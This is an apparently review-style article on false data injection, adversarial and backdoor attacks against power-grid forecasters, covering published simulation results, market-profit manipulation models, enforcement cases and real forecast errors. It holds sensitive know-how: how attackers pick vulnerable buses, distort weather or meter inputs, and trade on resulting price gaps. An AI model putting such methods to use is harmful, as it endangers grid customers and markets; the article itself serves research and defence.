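Conditions such as μ_a(100 − a) = 0 require one of two numbers to be zero. A solver can represent that choice with a yes-or-no variable and so find the exact answer for fairly large problems. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) solved a bilevel linear model on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, using a form of Benders' decomposition, which splits a large problem into two parts and solves them in turn. The attacker in their model falsifies data about the grid's current state to try to overload a chosen line. They found attacks that would leave lines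 overloaded after another component failed.

*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) looks for the smallest change in load that makes dispatch impossible, using a simplified dispatch model that includes the network. Any harmful change that the attacker finds sets an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, and a rule for adjusting generators that works for every change up to some size sets a lower bound. The paper proves that the two bounds meet under mild assumptions. In the two-plant example, the smallest harmful change is 50 MW, the difference between 200 MW of capacity and 150 MW of demand. The paper considers changes in the load itself, but the size of the smallest harmful change also indicates how large a forecast error a given set of running plants can absorb.

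### Why on-off decisions are harder

The optimality conditions rule out a schedule as the cheapest if shifting a little output between plants would save money. This test does not work for the decision to switch a plant on, because the operator cannot make that change a little at a time.

Suppose plant B costs $1,000 to start and must produce at least 40 MW when it is on. If the forecast is 110 MW, plant A cannot meet demand alone, so the operator starts plant B at 40 MW and runs plant A at 70 MW. One more megawatt would come from plant A, so λ is $20. At that price plant B loses money on every megawatt-hour. The operator cannot justify starting it from the conditions alone and has to compare whole schedules.

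Seven generators that can each be on or off in each of 24 hours have 2¹⁶⁸ possible schedules, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰. Rules on how long a plant must stay on or off eliminate most of them, and modern software is very good at finding a cheap schedule for one forecast. An attacker, however, needs to know how the operator would respond to each false forecast under consideration.

Gradients are little help either. Plant B stays off as the forecast rises from 95 to 100 MW, but at 101 MW it comes on and the cost jumps by more than $1,000. Between such jumps, a small change in the forecast does not change the on-off schedule, so an attacker cannot tell from the slope which way to push the forecast.

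### Attacks on 14-bus and 118-bus grids

In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) extended their Swiss experiments to two standard test grids with transmission lines, one with 14 buses and the other with 118. They gave each grid about 15,000 MW of capacity, more than one and a half times the yearly peak. The attacker could falsify the temperatures used to forecast demand at a limited number of buses.

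The model has three levels. The attacker picks false temperatures, the operator commits plants a day ahead for the resulting forecast, and the operator then dispatches those plants to meet real demand at least cost. The attacker wants that last cost, which includes a charge for shedding load, to be as high as possible. In a simplified form:

maximize R(u) by choosing the false temperatures at no more than N buses

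where u is the cheapest on-off schedule for the false forecast plus reserve

and R(u) is the lowest cost of meeting real demand with the plants in u

Chen and colleagues model an informed attacker who knows the grid's layout and limits and chooses targets with a greedy search rather than an exact method. The attacker adds one bus at a time, picking a vulnerable load near generators and lines that are close to their limits. The attacker then finds the highest and lowest forecasts that false temperatures can produce for that load, runs unit commitment with each, and keeps the one more likely to change the schedule. An uninformed attacker picks buses at random and pushes each forecast up or down.

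The simulation covered 122 days on the 14-bus grid with a 3% reserve. With accurate weather data, there was no load shedding. When the informed attacker could change temperature data by 5°F, the grid shed load on more than 100 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough to cause shedding on more than 40 days. Random attacks, which don't require a map of the grid, also caused shedding, but on fewer days for the same number of falsified forecasts.

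For the 118-bus grid, Chen and colleagues give an example from only one day. Falsifying five or ten bus forecasts led the operator to leave several generators off, which overloaded lines and caused load shedding. A single day can't show how often this would happen. They report no costs for either grid. Their only cost figures come from the earlier seven-generator simulation, where falsely high forecasts sometimes added several times the normal hourly operating cost.

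The results are a lower bound on the harm an informed attacker could do in this model, because the published greedy search stops as soon as the schedule changes. A different choice of buses might have led to a more harmful schedule.

The shedding rates are probably much higher than real grids would see, though. The standard 14-bus grid has at most five generators, so if Chen and colleagues kept that layout, their plants averaged at least 3,100 MW each. Leaving one off would remove capacity equal to a third of peak demand. A single bus can also account for much of the demand, since the largest load in the standard data is 36% of the total. If the study kept those proportions, lowering the forecast for that bus by 10% would cut about 320 MW from a 9,000 MW total forecast, more than the whole reserve.

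The grid also had far more capacity than it needed on every day when load was shed. The spare plants were off, so how much load an operator would actually have shed depends on how quickly it could have started some of them.

### False renewable forecasts

Two studies have simulated how false weather data fed into wind or solar forecasts affects a power grid. One of them, *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used a 30-bus test grid. The attacker's optimization problem includes the neural forecaster, which makes an exact solution impractical. The study instead searches for attacks step by step with a method based on proximal gradient descent, which may miss the worst attack. It reports severe economic losses and, in some cases, the collapse of the power system.

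In *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting*, Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who chose which renewable plants to target and when. They tested white-box attacks and black-box attacks that used substitute models on a 39-bus grid, varying the share of renewable power and the strength of the attack. They too report very large losses and possible collapse.

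In their review of machine learning in power grids, Zhang and colleagues report that when Ruan's group altered weather data by 10%, the average error of a solar forecast more than tripled, at a cost of over $700 every ten minutes, or $4,200 an hour. If the cost figure comes from the 30-bus grid, which in its standard form serves only about 280 MW, the loss is roughly $15 for every megawatt-hour delivered. That would be a substantial but far from disastrous increase in the cost of power.

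In an optimization study, a reported collapse often means that the solver found no schedule that satisfies every limit. A real operator in that position would usually break one of the limits on purpose, by shedding some load, to keep the rest of the grid running. This harms the customers who lose power, but it does much less harm than a blackout of the whole system.

Zhang and colleagues also doubt that such an attack would go unnoticed. Weather forecasts are public, so an operator could easily spot a change to just one kind of data. The 10% limit makes detection more likely, because errors of that size in sunshine or wind would often stand out against a second forecast.

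### Forecasts of inertia

Some operators also need to forecast inertia, the tendency of spinning generators to keep turning when supply suddenly drops. Inertia slows the fall in the grid's frequency, which gives reserves time to respond. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries usually connect through electronics and add little inertia, so the total changes with the weather. An operator that expects low inertia can run extra conventional plants or buy faster reserves.

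Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting*, attacked inertia forecasts by falsifying the demand and generation forecasts used as inputs. They considered attacks on both live inputs and training data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker tries to raise operating costs as much as possible while keeping the forecast error small, because a large error might trigger a check. Corrupting the training data is a bilevel problem, because the attacker has to anticipate how the operator will fit its model to the altered data. Chen and colleagues solved it with gradient descent, alternating between the attacker's problem and the operator's.

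Kortmann and Cramer (2026) report in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* that changing the inputs by 5% raised the average error of the inertia forecast by only 2% to 3%, but could significantly raise operating costs. The study's measure suggests that the increase in error is relative to the normal error, in which case an error of 5% would become about 5.1%. An operator that watched only the average forecast error would probably have seen nothing unusual.

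Cost may not be the right measure of harm from a biased inertia forecast. If the forecast is too low, the operator pays for protection it does not need. A forecast that is too high saves money on most days, and the operator discovers the error only when a large plant fails and the frequency falls too fast. A simulation that counts daily operating costs but omits such failures would therefore show the more dangerous error as a saving.

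### Restoring power after an outage

A grid has the least room for error when it is recovering from a blackout. Chao and colleagues tested how their sparse attack on building-load forecasts affects this recovery in a modified 123-bus local network. After an outage, the network splits into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own, and each reconnects its customers in stages. One optimization program plans the stages from the forecast loads, and a second program checks whether each stage is feasible with the real loads.

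Chao and colleagues falsified the forecasts at seven buses. Each sparsity figure below is the smallest number of weather entries altered per attack step that made a stage fail.

| Microgrid | Entries altered | Stage that failed | Share of load not restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | Third | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Third | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 81.0% |

The errors that caused this were small. In microgrid 4, the plan was based on a load of 2,822 kW at the second stage, but the real load was 2,844 kW, 0.8% higher. In microgrids 2 and 3, the differences were 9 and 6 kW, less than half a percent. The attack did not change the order in which the planner reconnected customers, but the same plan failed under the real loads.

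The microgrids had enough capacity, but the simulation restricted how they could use it. In each microgrid, one inverter sets the voltage and frequency while others supply additional power. The simulation fixes the output of those other inverters at the planned level, so the main one has to absorb every error, and after the first stage its output can change only at a limited rate. In microgrid 4, the other inverters supplied about 2,185 kW, so letting them adjust by 1% would have covered an error of 22 kW. However, the failures occurred on individual phases of the three-phase supply, where the balance is tighter.

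This result mainly shows that the plan tolerates too little forecast error. Chao and colleagues assume an accurate forecaster, but nobody can forecast the load of a few streets to within 1% after a blackout, when heaters and refrigerators all start at once. A plan that fails at a 0.8% error would often fail without any attacker. Crews would also retry a failed stage with fewer customers, so much of the 81% would be delayed instead of lost. Chao and colleagues recommend two changes that would also help against ordinary forecast errors. Planners would account explicitly for uncertain loads, and they would use the other inverters more heavily in early stages to leave the main one more spare capacity later.

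### The largest error or the highest cost

Most of the experiments on forecasters measured how far an attack could move the forecast, not how much the attack could cost. *Risk-Aware Objective-Based Forecasting in Inertia Management* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mismatch in ordinary practice, where forecasters minimize statistical error and operators minimize cost.

For an operator, the difference may simply be the direction of the error. Suppose an attacker can raise the 9,000 MW forecast by 1,000 MW or lower it by 900 MW. An attacker who wants the largest error will raise it, which wastes some of the operator's money, but lowering it to 8,100 MW does more harm because it leaves a gap of 657 MW.

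On the customer's side of the market, Kortmann and Cramer simulated a factory that uses a neural network's forecast of German electricity prices to shift its production to the cheapest hours of the next day. One attack made the forecast as wrong as possible. Another tried to invert the day's price pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The second attack cost the factory more, although the first caused forecast errors two to three times as large.

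The reason is that the factory has to make a fixed amount each day. If P is the forecast price in each hour and p is the factory's power use, adding the same amount k to every price changes the expected bill to

Σ (P + k)p = ΣPp + kΣp

The last term is the same for every schedule, so it does not change which schedule is cheapest. Suppose power will cost $40 in one hour and $60 in the next. If the forecast is $140 and $160, it is $100 too high in both hours, but the factory still runs in the cheaper one. If the forecast is $60 and $40, it is off by only $20 in each hour, but the factory runs in the more expensive one. The error-maximizing attack mostly shifted the whole forecast price curve up or down, so it did the factory little harm.

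Flexible production normally saved the factory 3.2% to 8.3% of its electricity costs, depending on its spare capacity. The factory kept about 90% of that saving under attacks whose changes Kortmann and Cramer judged small enough to escape notice. Much larger changes in the pattern-reversing attack could eliminate the saving, and the most flexible factories then lost the most.

This result may not apply unchanged to an operator, because the most damaging kind of forecast error depends on the decision being made. A demand forecast that is too low by the same amount in every hour does not change the ranking of hours, but it can leave too few plants on all day.

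*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the forecaster behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. Older backdoor attacks aim only to make the forecast match a preset false one. The new method, GridTroj, chooses a false forecast according to the operating cost it will cause. The paper compares the two aims on economic dispatch in local networks with 13 to 123 buses.

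On average, forecasts from a clean model led to costs 1.3% above the ideal. The two older backdoor attacks raised that to 13.3% and 15.0%, and GridTroj raised it to 18.5%. Without its cost-planning component, GridTroj raised it to only 13.6%, so targeting cost accounted for about five percentage points. GridTroj also did more damage per unit of forecast distortion.

The advantage of targeting cost is clear but moderate, since attacks that ignored cost still did most of the damage. Two older cost-oriented attacks in the same comparison did worse than the error-based backdoors, at 12.3% and 10.3%, but they used older forecasting models and differed in other ways, so their results are not evidence against targeting cost. All the backdoor attacks also assume access to the training data, which falsifying a weather feed does not provide.

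In one example from *Mind the Intention*, a falsely high solar forecast left batteries without enough charge for the evening, when electric cars needed power. The severity of the outcome depended on the operator's options. Slowing the cars' charging raised costs and annoyed some drivers, but without that option the solver found no workable schedule.

### What the simulations leave out

Nearly all the simulations give the operator fewer options than it would have in practice. Most of these omissions exaggerate the damage, though a few understate it.

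| What the simulations omit | Effect on the simulated damage |
|---|---|
| Starting more plants during the day | Too high |
| Imports from neighboring grids | Too high |
| Operators who question or adjust a forecast | Too high |
| Day-ahead markets that schedule plants from buyers' bids | Too high, if the attacker reaches only the operator's forecast |
| Reserves larger than 3% | Too high |
| Breakdowns of plants and lines | Too low |
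| Ordinary errors in other forecasts on the same day | Usually too low |
| Transmission limits, where the model has no network | Too low |
| Better attacks than the search found | Too low |

Starting plants during the day probably matters most. In the 760 MW example, an operator with 500 MW of fast-starting plants and 300 MW of available imports would shed no load, but would pay high prices for a few hours. A simulation that fixed the schedule a day ahead would count that day as a failure. The operator can do more if it notices the forecast error early, so an attacker who knew this would leave the morning forecast alone and falsify only the evening peak.

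Imports are less dependable because neighboring grids share the same weather. If a false forecast affects only one region, its neighbors still have their usual spare power. But if the false data came from a weather service or model that several regions use, their operators might all be short of power at once.

An operator's judgment is the hardest of these to simulate. A forecaster who compares several weather services might reject a false forecast before it affected any schedule, or might trust it because it looked like an ordinary warm day. Past forecast errors that no attacker caused are a better guide to how operators cope than a model in which they do nothing.

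Plant breakdowns matter in these simulations because reserves exist partly to cover them. Suppose demand will be 9,000 MW, but an attack lowers the forecast to 8,800 MW. The operator commits 9,064 MW, which still covers demand, so a simulation without breakdowns shows no harm. If a 500 MW plant then fails, the operator is 436 MW short. With a correct forecast, the shortfall would have been 230 MW, which imports or fast-starting plants could cover more easily.

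## Models of manipulating forecasts for market profit

The extra costs in the scheduling simulations are also income for some market participants. When an operator buys emergency power because its forecast was too low, the owners of fast-starting plants collect the high price. Someone might therefore falsify a forecast to make money rather than to cause an outage. A plant owner could make the operator schedule more of the plant's output. A trader could push the day-ahead price away from the real-time price and trade on the difference. A company could falsify the forecasts a competitor relies on, so that the competitor buys or sells at the wrong hours.

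### Trading on a false price

Many American markets let traders with no plants or customers buy electricity a day ahead and sell the same amount back in real time. A trader who buys 100 MWh at $40 and sells it at $55 earns

100 × (55 − 40) = $1,500.

An attacker could create that gap by lowering the demand forecasts that buyers use. The buyers would bid for too little electricity, and the day-ahead price would fall. The next day, more expensive plants would have to cover the shortfall, which would raise the real-time price. An attacker could also raise the forecasts, sell a day ahead at the inflated price and buy back in real time.

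The profit depends on how many buyers share the bias. Suppose demand will be 9,000 MW in some hour, and every buyer uses the same falsified weather source, which lowers their bids by 3%. Suppose also that the missing 270 MW of day-ahead demand opens the $15 gap. If only a tenth of demand depended on that source, 27 MW would be missing, the gap would be about $1.50, and the trade would earn $150.

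The attacker's own purchase also closes part of the gap, because it puts back some of the missing demand. If the gap shrinks in proportion, a purchase of q MWh earns

profit = q × 15 × (1 − q/270)

A purchase of 100 MWh now earns $944 instead of $1,500. The attacker can earn at most about $1,013 for the hour, by buying 135 MWh. Purchases by other traders also reduce the attacker's profit. If traders with accurate forecasts notice the low price and buy 170 MWh, the attacker's 100 MWh closes the rest of the gap and earns nothing. Those traders have a strong incentive to buy, since they can make the same profit legally.

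The operator may also reduce the gap. PJM uses its own forecast to commit extra plants after the day-ahead prices are settled. If that forecast is correct, more plants will be ready the next day and the real-time price will rise less. The attacker would therefore profit most from a source that misled buyers, other traders and the operator.

Real-time prices also move for many other reasons. If the gap averaged $15 with a day-to-day standard deviation of $30, the attacker would lose money on roughly three days in ten. Repeating the trade on 16 days would cut the chance of an overall loss to about 2%, assuming the days were independent and the variation roughly bell-shaped. But a weather source that is wrong in the same direction for 16 days is easier to catch, and New England's forecasters already compare each service's accuracy over the past week.

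The calculation is different for New England's market because the operator's forecast directly affects the day-ahead result. An attacker might need to distort only that forecast. A falsely high forecast would probably raise the separate payment for meeting the forecast and lower the ordinary energy price. The owner of a physical plant could then gain, and a trader who had bought ordinary energy in the day-ahead market might also find a price gap to exploit.

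### A plant owner who inflates the demand forecast

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets*, modelled a corrupt plant owner who biases the forecast behind economic dispatch. This forecast looks only 10 to 15 minutes ahead and comes from current meter readings. The owner falsifies some of the readings so that the operator schedules more of the owner's output. In simplified form, the owner tries to

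maximize p·s − c·g − α·n

Here s is the output that the operator schedules and pays for at price p, g is what the plant actually produces at cost c, and n is the number of falsified readings, each of which costs the attacker α. The model is bilevel because the operator chooses the cheapest schedule for the false forecast. If several schedules are equally cheap, the operator is assumed to choose the one most profitable for the attacker.

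Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of every plant's costs and limits, the transmission network, the current readings and the forecasting method. They argue that an outsider could estimate much of this, since fuel prices largely determine costs and past operation reveals many of the limits. The attacker can change at most ten readings, cannot change any demand reading by more than 5%, and cannot alter prices or control commands.

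They tested the attack on the 14-bus and 30-bus grids, with one corrupt plant in each and a fixed price of $30 per MWh. For each level of total demand, they averaged the results over 100 random ways of spreading it among the buses.

| Grid | Extra profit at 1,200–1,450 MW | Profit under attack at 1,250 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | More than $400 per hour | About 3 times normal |
| 30-bus | About $200 per hour | About twice normal |

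On the 14-bus grid, the attack earned nothing when total demand was 1,150 MW or less, because cheaper plants could cover even the inflated forecast and the operator never called on the corrupt plant. The gains also shrank when demand came close to the grid's full capacity, because there was little left to schedule.

In one of the paper's examples, the attacker raises the forecast from 1,200 to 1,260 MW and earns $1,700 an hour. Selling 60 MW for an hour at $30 per MWh brings in $1,800, and ten falsified readings at $10 each cost $100, so the figures match a plant that is paid for 60 MW and produces none of it. Scheduled generation costs rise by $1,500, which implies that the plant's power costs $25 per MWh. If the owner had produced the 60 MW, the profit would have been only $200 after the cost of the attack. Most of the gain in this example is therefore payment for power the plant never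 delivered, which a market could prevent by checking delivery with a separate, trustworthy meter.

In a second example, the attacker moves 5 MW of reported demand from one bus to another, leaving the total unchanged, and earns $460 an hour. This works because a transmission line is at its limit and the operator has to change its plants' output to protect it. With four falsified readings and a margin of $5 per MWh, that profit corresponds to about 100 MW of extra output. An operator that checked only the total forecast would find nothing wrong. The example is extreme, though, because a single bus has 91% of the grid's demand.

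The fixed price is a weakness in both examples. In the two-plant dispatch problem, the plant that was only partly in use set the cost of one more megawatt. By the same rule, a corrupt plant that offered its power at its true cost of $25 and ran below full output would set a price of $25 at its own bus, and so earn no margin on the power it actually produced. To earn $5 per MWh, the owner would have to offer the power at more than it cost, or some other limit would have to raise the price. However, an owner with several plants could gain on all of them from any price increase, which the model leaves out.

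These simulations also use the simplest possible forecaster, which predicts that demand will stay as it is. A reading that is 5% too high therefore makes the forecast for that bus 5% too high. The forecast changes only as much as the false reading warrants, and a more robust neural network would not prevent this.

### Protecting the meters that matter

Liu and colleagues propose securing a few meters to make the attack unprofitable. Their method calculates the most extra profit the attacker could make under any feasible pattern of demand, then selects the meter whose protection would reduce that profit most. It repeats these steps, adding one meter at a time, until the extra profit is almost zero. This shortcut may not find the smallest possible set of meters.

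When no transmission line was near its limit, protecting the corrupt plant's own output meter was enough on either grid. With one line near its limit, the 14-bus grid needed three protected meters out of 56, and the 30-bus grid needed two out of 108. Protecting the standard set of meters that secures the operator's estimate of the grid's current state was less effective. On the 30-bus grid, the attacker could still gain $1,815 an hour in one case, because false readings for a plant and a customer at the same bus can cancel out.

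These small numbers assume the operator knows which owner is corrupt. An operator that suspected every owner would have to protect the combined sets of meters for all the plants, which could take many more meters. Protecting every demand meter, 11 on the smaller grid and 20 on the larger one, would always stop this attack. Protecting meters would not help against a false weather feed, which reaches the forecaster from outside the operator's own metering.

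### Misleading a factory about prices

A company could also try to harm a competitor by manipulating the competitor's price forecasts. In Kortmann and Cramer's factory simulation, a convolutional network forecast prices from the previous day's prices and the published day-ahead forecasts of German demand, wind and solar output. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and altered these inputs. False weather data could have a similar effect by distorting the wind and solar forecasts that the network uses.

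The more harmful of their two attacks aimed to reflect the day's prices around their average and exaggerate the result threefold:

target price = average − 3 × (forecast price − average)

If the forecast prices for two hours are $40 and $60, the average is $50 and the targets are $80 and $20, which makes the cheaper hour look far more expensive than the other.

The geometry of linear programs explains why this attack cost the factory more than the one that caused larger forecast errors. Consider a factory that needs 2 MWh over two hours and can run at anything from 0.5 to 1.5 MW. If each possible schedule is a point on a graph, with the first hour's power on one axis and the second hour's on the other, the schedules form a straight line segment. At one end, the factory runs at 1.5 MW and then 0.5 MW; at the other, it does the reverse. The bill changes at a constant rate along the segment,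 so the cheapest schedule is always at one of the ends, unless the two prices are equal. With true prices of $40 and $60, the bills are:

| Schedule | Bill |
|---|---|
| 1.5 MW, then 0.5 MW | $90 |
| 1 MW in both hours | $100 |
| 0.5 MW, then 1.5 MW | $110 |

The forecast affects the bill only by determining which end the factory chooses. A forecast of $49 and $51 leads to the same choice as the true prices and saves the same $10. A false forecast does no harm unless it reverses the order of the prices, in which case the factory pays $20 more than it needed to.

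For a whole day, the segment becomes a many-sided solid in 24 dimensions, and a cheapest schedule is always at one of its corners. The forecast prices determine the direction in which cost falls, and the solver picks the corner furthest in that direction. Every schedule uses the same total energy, so raising all the prices equally adds the same amount to each schedule's cost and doesn't affect the choice. Doubling all the prices doesn't affect it either, because the direction stays the same, but reflecting the prices reverses the direction.

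This also suggests why small attacks did so little damage. The first hours to switch order in the forecast are those with nearly equal prices, and confusing them costs little. If the true prices in the two-hour example were $49 and $51, choosing the wrong hour would cost $2 instead of $20.

A uniform shift would matter to a factory that could produce less on expensive days. If the factory earned $70 in product sales per megawatt-hour, it would shut down in response to a forecast of $140 and $160, even though production would have been profitable at the true prices. The result therefore applies to factories with a fixed daily quota.

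Kortmann and Cramer repeated the simulation with models of four electrolysis plants in November 2024. The table gives the monthly saving from flexible production without an attack and how much the price-reversing attack added to the bill. The smaller limit on changes to the inputs is about a tenth of each input's standard deviation, the largest change they thought a person might overlook. The larger limit is five times that.

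| Plant | Saving without attack | Added cost, smaller limit | Added cost, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminum | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Under the smaller limit, all four plants kept more than 90% of their savings. The hydrogen plant's €40,900 loss is less than 0.6% of its monthly electricity bill, so a competitor would gain very little from causing it. Under the larger limit, the aluminum plant would have done better by ignoring the forecast and running steadily, but Kortmann and Cramer judged changes of that size easy to see. They based this on graphs of the altered data, not on a test with plant staff or detection software.

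In the summer months of 2024, the most flexible factory still saved money under the larger limit, but in winter its savings fell to about zero. Solar power regularly lowers summer prices around midday, and the attack could not easily reverse this pattern.

The simulation measures the factory's loss, not the attacker's profit. When a factory buys at the wrong hour, the extra money goes to whoever is selling then, and in a large market the attacker would receive only a small share of it.

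### A battery that buys high and sells low

Battery owners can lose more money from a false price forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) simulated a 1,200 kWh battery that trades on the day-ahead market. Its owner forecasts the next day's prices from forecasts of residual load (demand minus wind and solar output), then calculates when to charge and discharge.

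The attacker, who sees neither the forecaster nor the trading program, trains a substitute network to predict the owner's trades directly from the residual load forecasts, then uses the network's gradients to alter those forecasts in a single step. The attacker aims only to flatten the trades towards their historical average, on the theory that a battery trading the same amount at all hours earns less.

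Cramer tested three price forecasters on every day of 2019. With either of the two neural networks, profits fell quickly as the changes grew and eventually turned into losses. In one example from July, the battery charged between 6 and 7 a.m., when the price peaked. The third forecaster was a LASSO regression, a linear model whose fitting method shrinks the weights towards zero. Its profits fell much more slowly, but without an attack it earned considerably less than the neural networks. Cramer attributes its robustness to a large constant term, which makes its forecasts depend less on the inputs.

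An earlier version, Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, covered a chlorine plant as well as a battery. The attack disturbed both schedules, but most of the considerable financial losses came from the battery. This makes sense, because a factory has to buy electricity anyway, and a bad forecast only makes it buy at worse times. A battery is run to profit from price differences, so a bad forecast can make it lose money on every cycle. A battery owner who noticed several losing days in a row could stop trading to limit the damage.

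These studies have one attacker and one victim. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (2025) instead models a market in which several microgrids act strategically, each anticipating how the others and the market will respond. The study found that the microgrids could artificially reduce consumption by up to 12% without setting off alarms, and that this reduction could rise by a further 14% to 22% depending on how the market monitored its data. More solar power reduced the effect of attacks in some ways but also created new risks.

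### How market-manipulation law would apply

American law would probably treat a falsified forecast as market manipulation if the attacker meant to profit from wholesale electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), issued against a paper mill, sets out the rule. The rule prohibits conduct that is fraudulent or deceptive, is done with the required state of mind, such as intent, and is connected with electricity sales or transmission under FERC's authority. It covers a business practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any entity." At the time, the penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day, and FERC could also order the violator to hand over the profits.

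A trader who falsified a weather feed and then bought electricity at the resulting low price would seem to meet every condition. The deceived party could be a buyer, a weather company or the operator, since the rule protects "any entity." A plant owner who collected payment for undelivered power would be a simpler case. Someone who misled a factory's price forecast might fall outside the rule if the factory bought its power at retail, which FERC generally does not regulate. A gambler who tampered with a thermometer only to win a bet on the temperature would probably lack both the required intent and the connection to the power market. Ordinary laws against fraud and computer intrusion could still apply in these last two cases.

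The European Union's counterpart is the Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT). It prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation, which include giving false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of wholesale energy. Spreading information that one knows, or ought to know, is false can also count as manipulation. False weather data that led buyers to underestimate demand would fit this description well, at least if the attacker meant to influence the market.

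Britain has kept its own version of REMIT, which also requires companies to publish inside information that could move prices. Regulation Tomorrow's *Ofgem publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4* (2026) describes an April letter in which Ofgem, the energy regulator, objected to how companies were using a 100 MW threshold to decide what to publish, because it feared this made the market less transparent. If a company discovered that false data had distorted its planned output by 80 MW, a rigid threshold could keep other traders from finding out.

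### Cases that resemble forecast manipulation

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, the Maine paper mill in FERC's 2013 order, manipulated a very simple demand forecast. In 2007 it joined a New England program that paid customers for using less electricity than expected. The operator predicted each customer's normal use, or baseline, by averaging its consumption over its first five business days in the program. On those days, Lincoln turned down its own generator and bought replacement power from the grid, which raised its metered consumption from roughly 16 to 19 MW.

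Lincoln then returned to normal operation and offered a reduction almost every weekday at the lowest permitted price. The operator excluded days with an accepted offer when it updated the baseline, so the inflated figure barely changed for months. The extra electricity had cost Lincoln about $10,000, and it received $379,016 as its share of the payments. FERC ordered it to repay that sum with interest and imposed a $5 million penalty. A second Maine mill, Rumford Paper, settled similar allegations for a $10 million penalty and $2.8 million in repaid profits without admitting or denying them, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*.

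In machine-learning terms, Lincoln poisoned the forecast's training data by arranging for consumption to be unusual while the meter recorded it. The readings were accurate, so securing the meters would not have stopped the manipulation.

Other American cases involve companies that gave grid operators inaccurate information about their own capacity or operations. Berkshire Power, which is on FERC's list of penalties, admitted hiding plant maintenance and outages from New England's operator between 2008 and 2011. In California, two AES companies paid about $6 million in 2023, half of it a penalty, after FERC's investigators concluded that eight generating units could not reach their registered capacity. The investigators relied on rules that require accurate information, which are separate from the ban on manipulation. AES neither admitted nor denied the violations. Mondaq's *FERC approves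 enforcements settlements with two demand response providers* describes similar conduct by companies that sell reductions in their customers' demand. One of them, Leapfrog, submitted day-ahead bids over seven months in 2019 that mostly exceeded the total metered consumption of the customers meant to provide the reductions.

The largest recent penalty on the list also involves a claim about what demand would otherwise have been. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay $722 million and to return about $410 million to two grid operators. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency program that did not reduce energy use. None of these cases involved secretly altering the inputs to another party's forecast, although FERC's full list is long and may contain one that did.

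In Britain, some companies have profited from biased forecasts of their own output. Wind farms tell the grid operator how much they expect to generate. When the network cannot carry all that power, the operator pays some of them to turn off, and the payment depends on the forecast. At £60 per MWh, a farm that would have produced 80 MWh but predicted 100 could collect £6,000 instead of £4,800.

A Bloomberg investigation, carried by Energy Voice, compared wind farms' forecasts with their actual output from 2018 to June 2023. Nine traders, academics and market experts told Bloomberg that some operators exaggerated their forecasts. According to City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*, 40 of the 121 wind projects in the analysis overstated their output by an average of 10%, which may have added about £51 million to bills since 2018. Consistent overestimates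 do not prove intent, since a poor forecasting model could also cause them. Ofgem said it would take enforcement action if it found market abuse.

Two of the wind farms later made large payments for breaches involving their prices rather than inaccurate forecasts. Energy Voice reported that Dorenell had overstated its forecasts by about 26%, and Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* put Beatrice's overstatement at 6% to 10%. According to Ofgem, Dorenell paid £5.53 million because it had charged too much for reducing its output. Beatrice paid £33.14 million, also over its prices, and Ofgem noted that the company considered its breach unintentional.

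The inaccurate forecasts cause problems beyond the payments. NESO's *Types of Information Inaccuracies*, a document from Britain's grid operator, rates the cost of output notifications that are consistently too high or too low as "high." The control room does not trust these notifications enough to judge its spare capacity by them, so it uses its own forecasts. When a wind farm that overstated its output returns to normal after an instruction to turn down, it may deliver less power than the operator expects, which can disturb the grid's frequency.

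## Large forecast errors in real power systems

Grid operators sometimes misjudge demand badly even when no one has tampered with their forecasts. These errors are the best available evidence of how a biased forecast affects a working grid, because operators can respond in ways that most simulations leave out.

### Normal errors and bad days

PJM's day-ahead demand forecasts are usually close. Their average hourly error was 1.18% in September 2025 (PJM, 2025), 1.78% in December (PJM, 2026), 1.44% in April 2026 (PJM, May 2026) and 1.63% in June (PJM, July 2026). The Swiss networks that Chen and colleagues attacked had errors of 1.5% to 1.7% on clean data, which made them about as accurate as a large operator's forecasts. Under attack, their average errors rose to between 9% and 13%, roughly five to eleven times PJM's normal rate.

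Average forecast errors obscure the large errors on individual days that cause trouble. A critic quoted by S&P Global called the usual percentage measure "wholly inappropriate" for this reason. PJM's average hourly error for January 2026 looked normal at 1.73%, but *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists four days that month when the forecast missed the peak by more than 3%.

| Day | Average hourly error | Error at the peak | PJM's explanation |
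|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 1.74% too low | 3.56% too low | Colder than forecast |
| January 20 | 2.01% too high | 4.07% too high | Low demand after a holiday |
| January 27 | 4.59% too high | 7.65% too high | Much warmer than forecast |
| January 28 | 4.24% too high | 5.41% too high | Much warmer than forecast |

The average error on even the worst of these days was about half the smallest average error in the Swiss attacks, which lasted for weeks.

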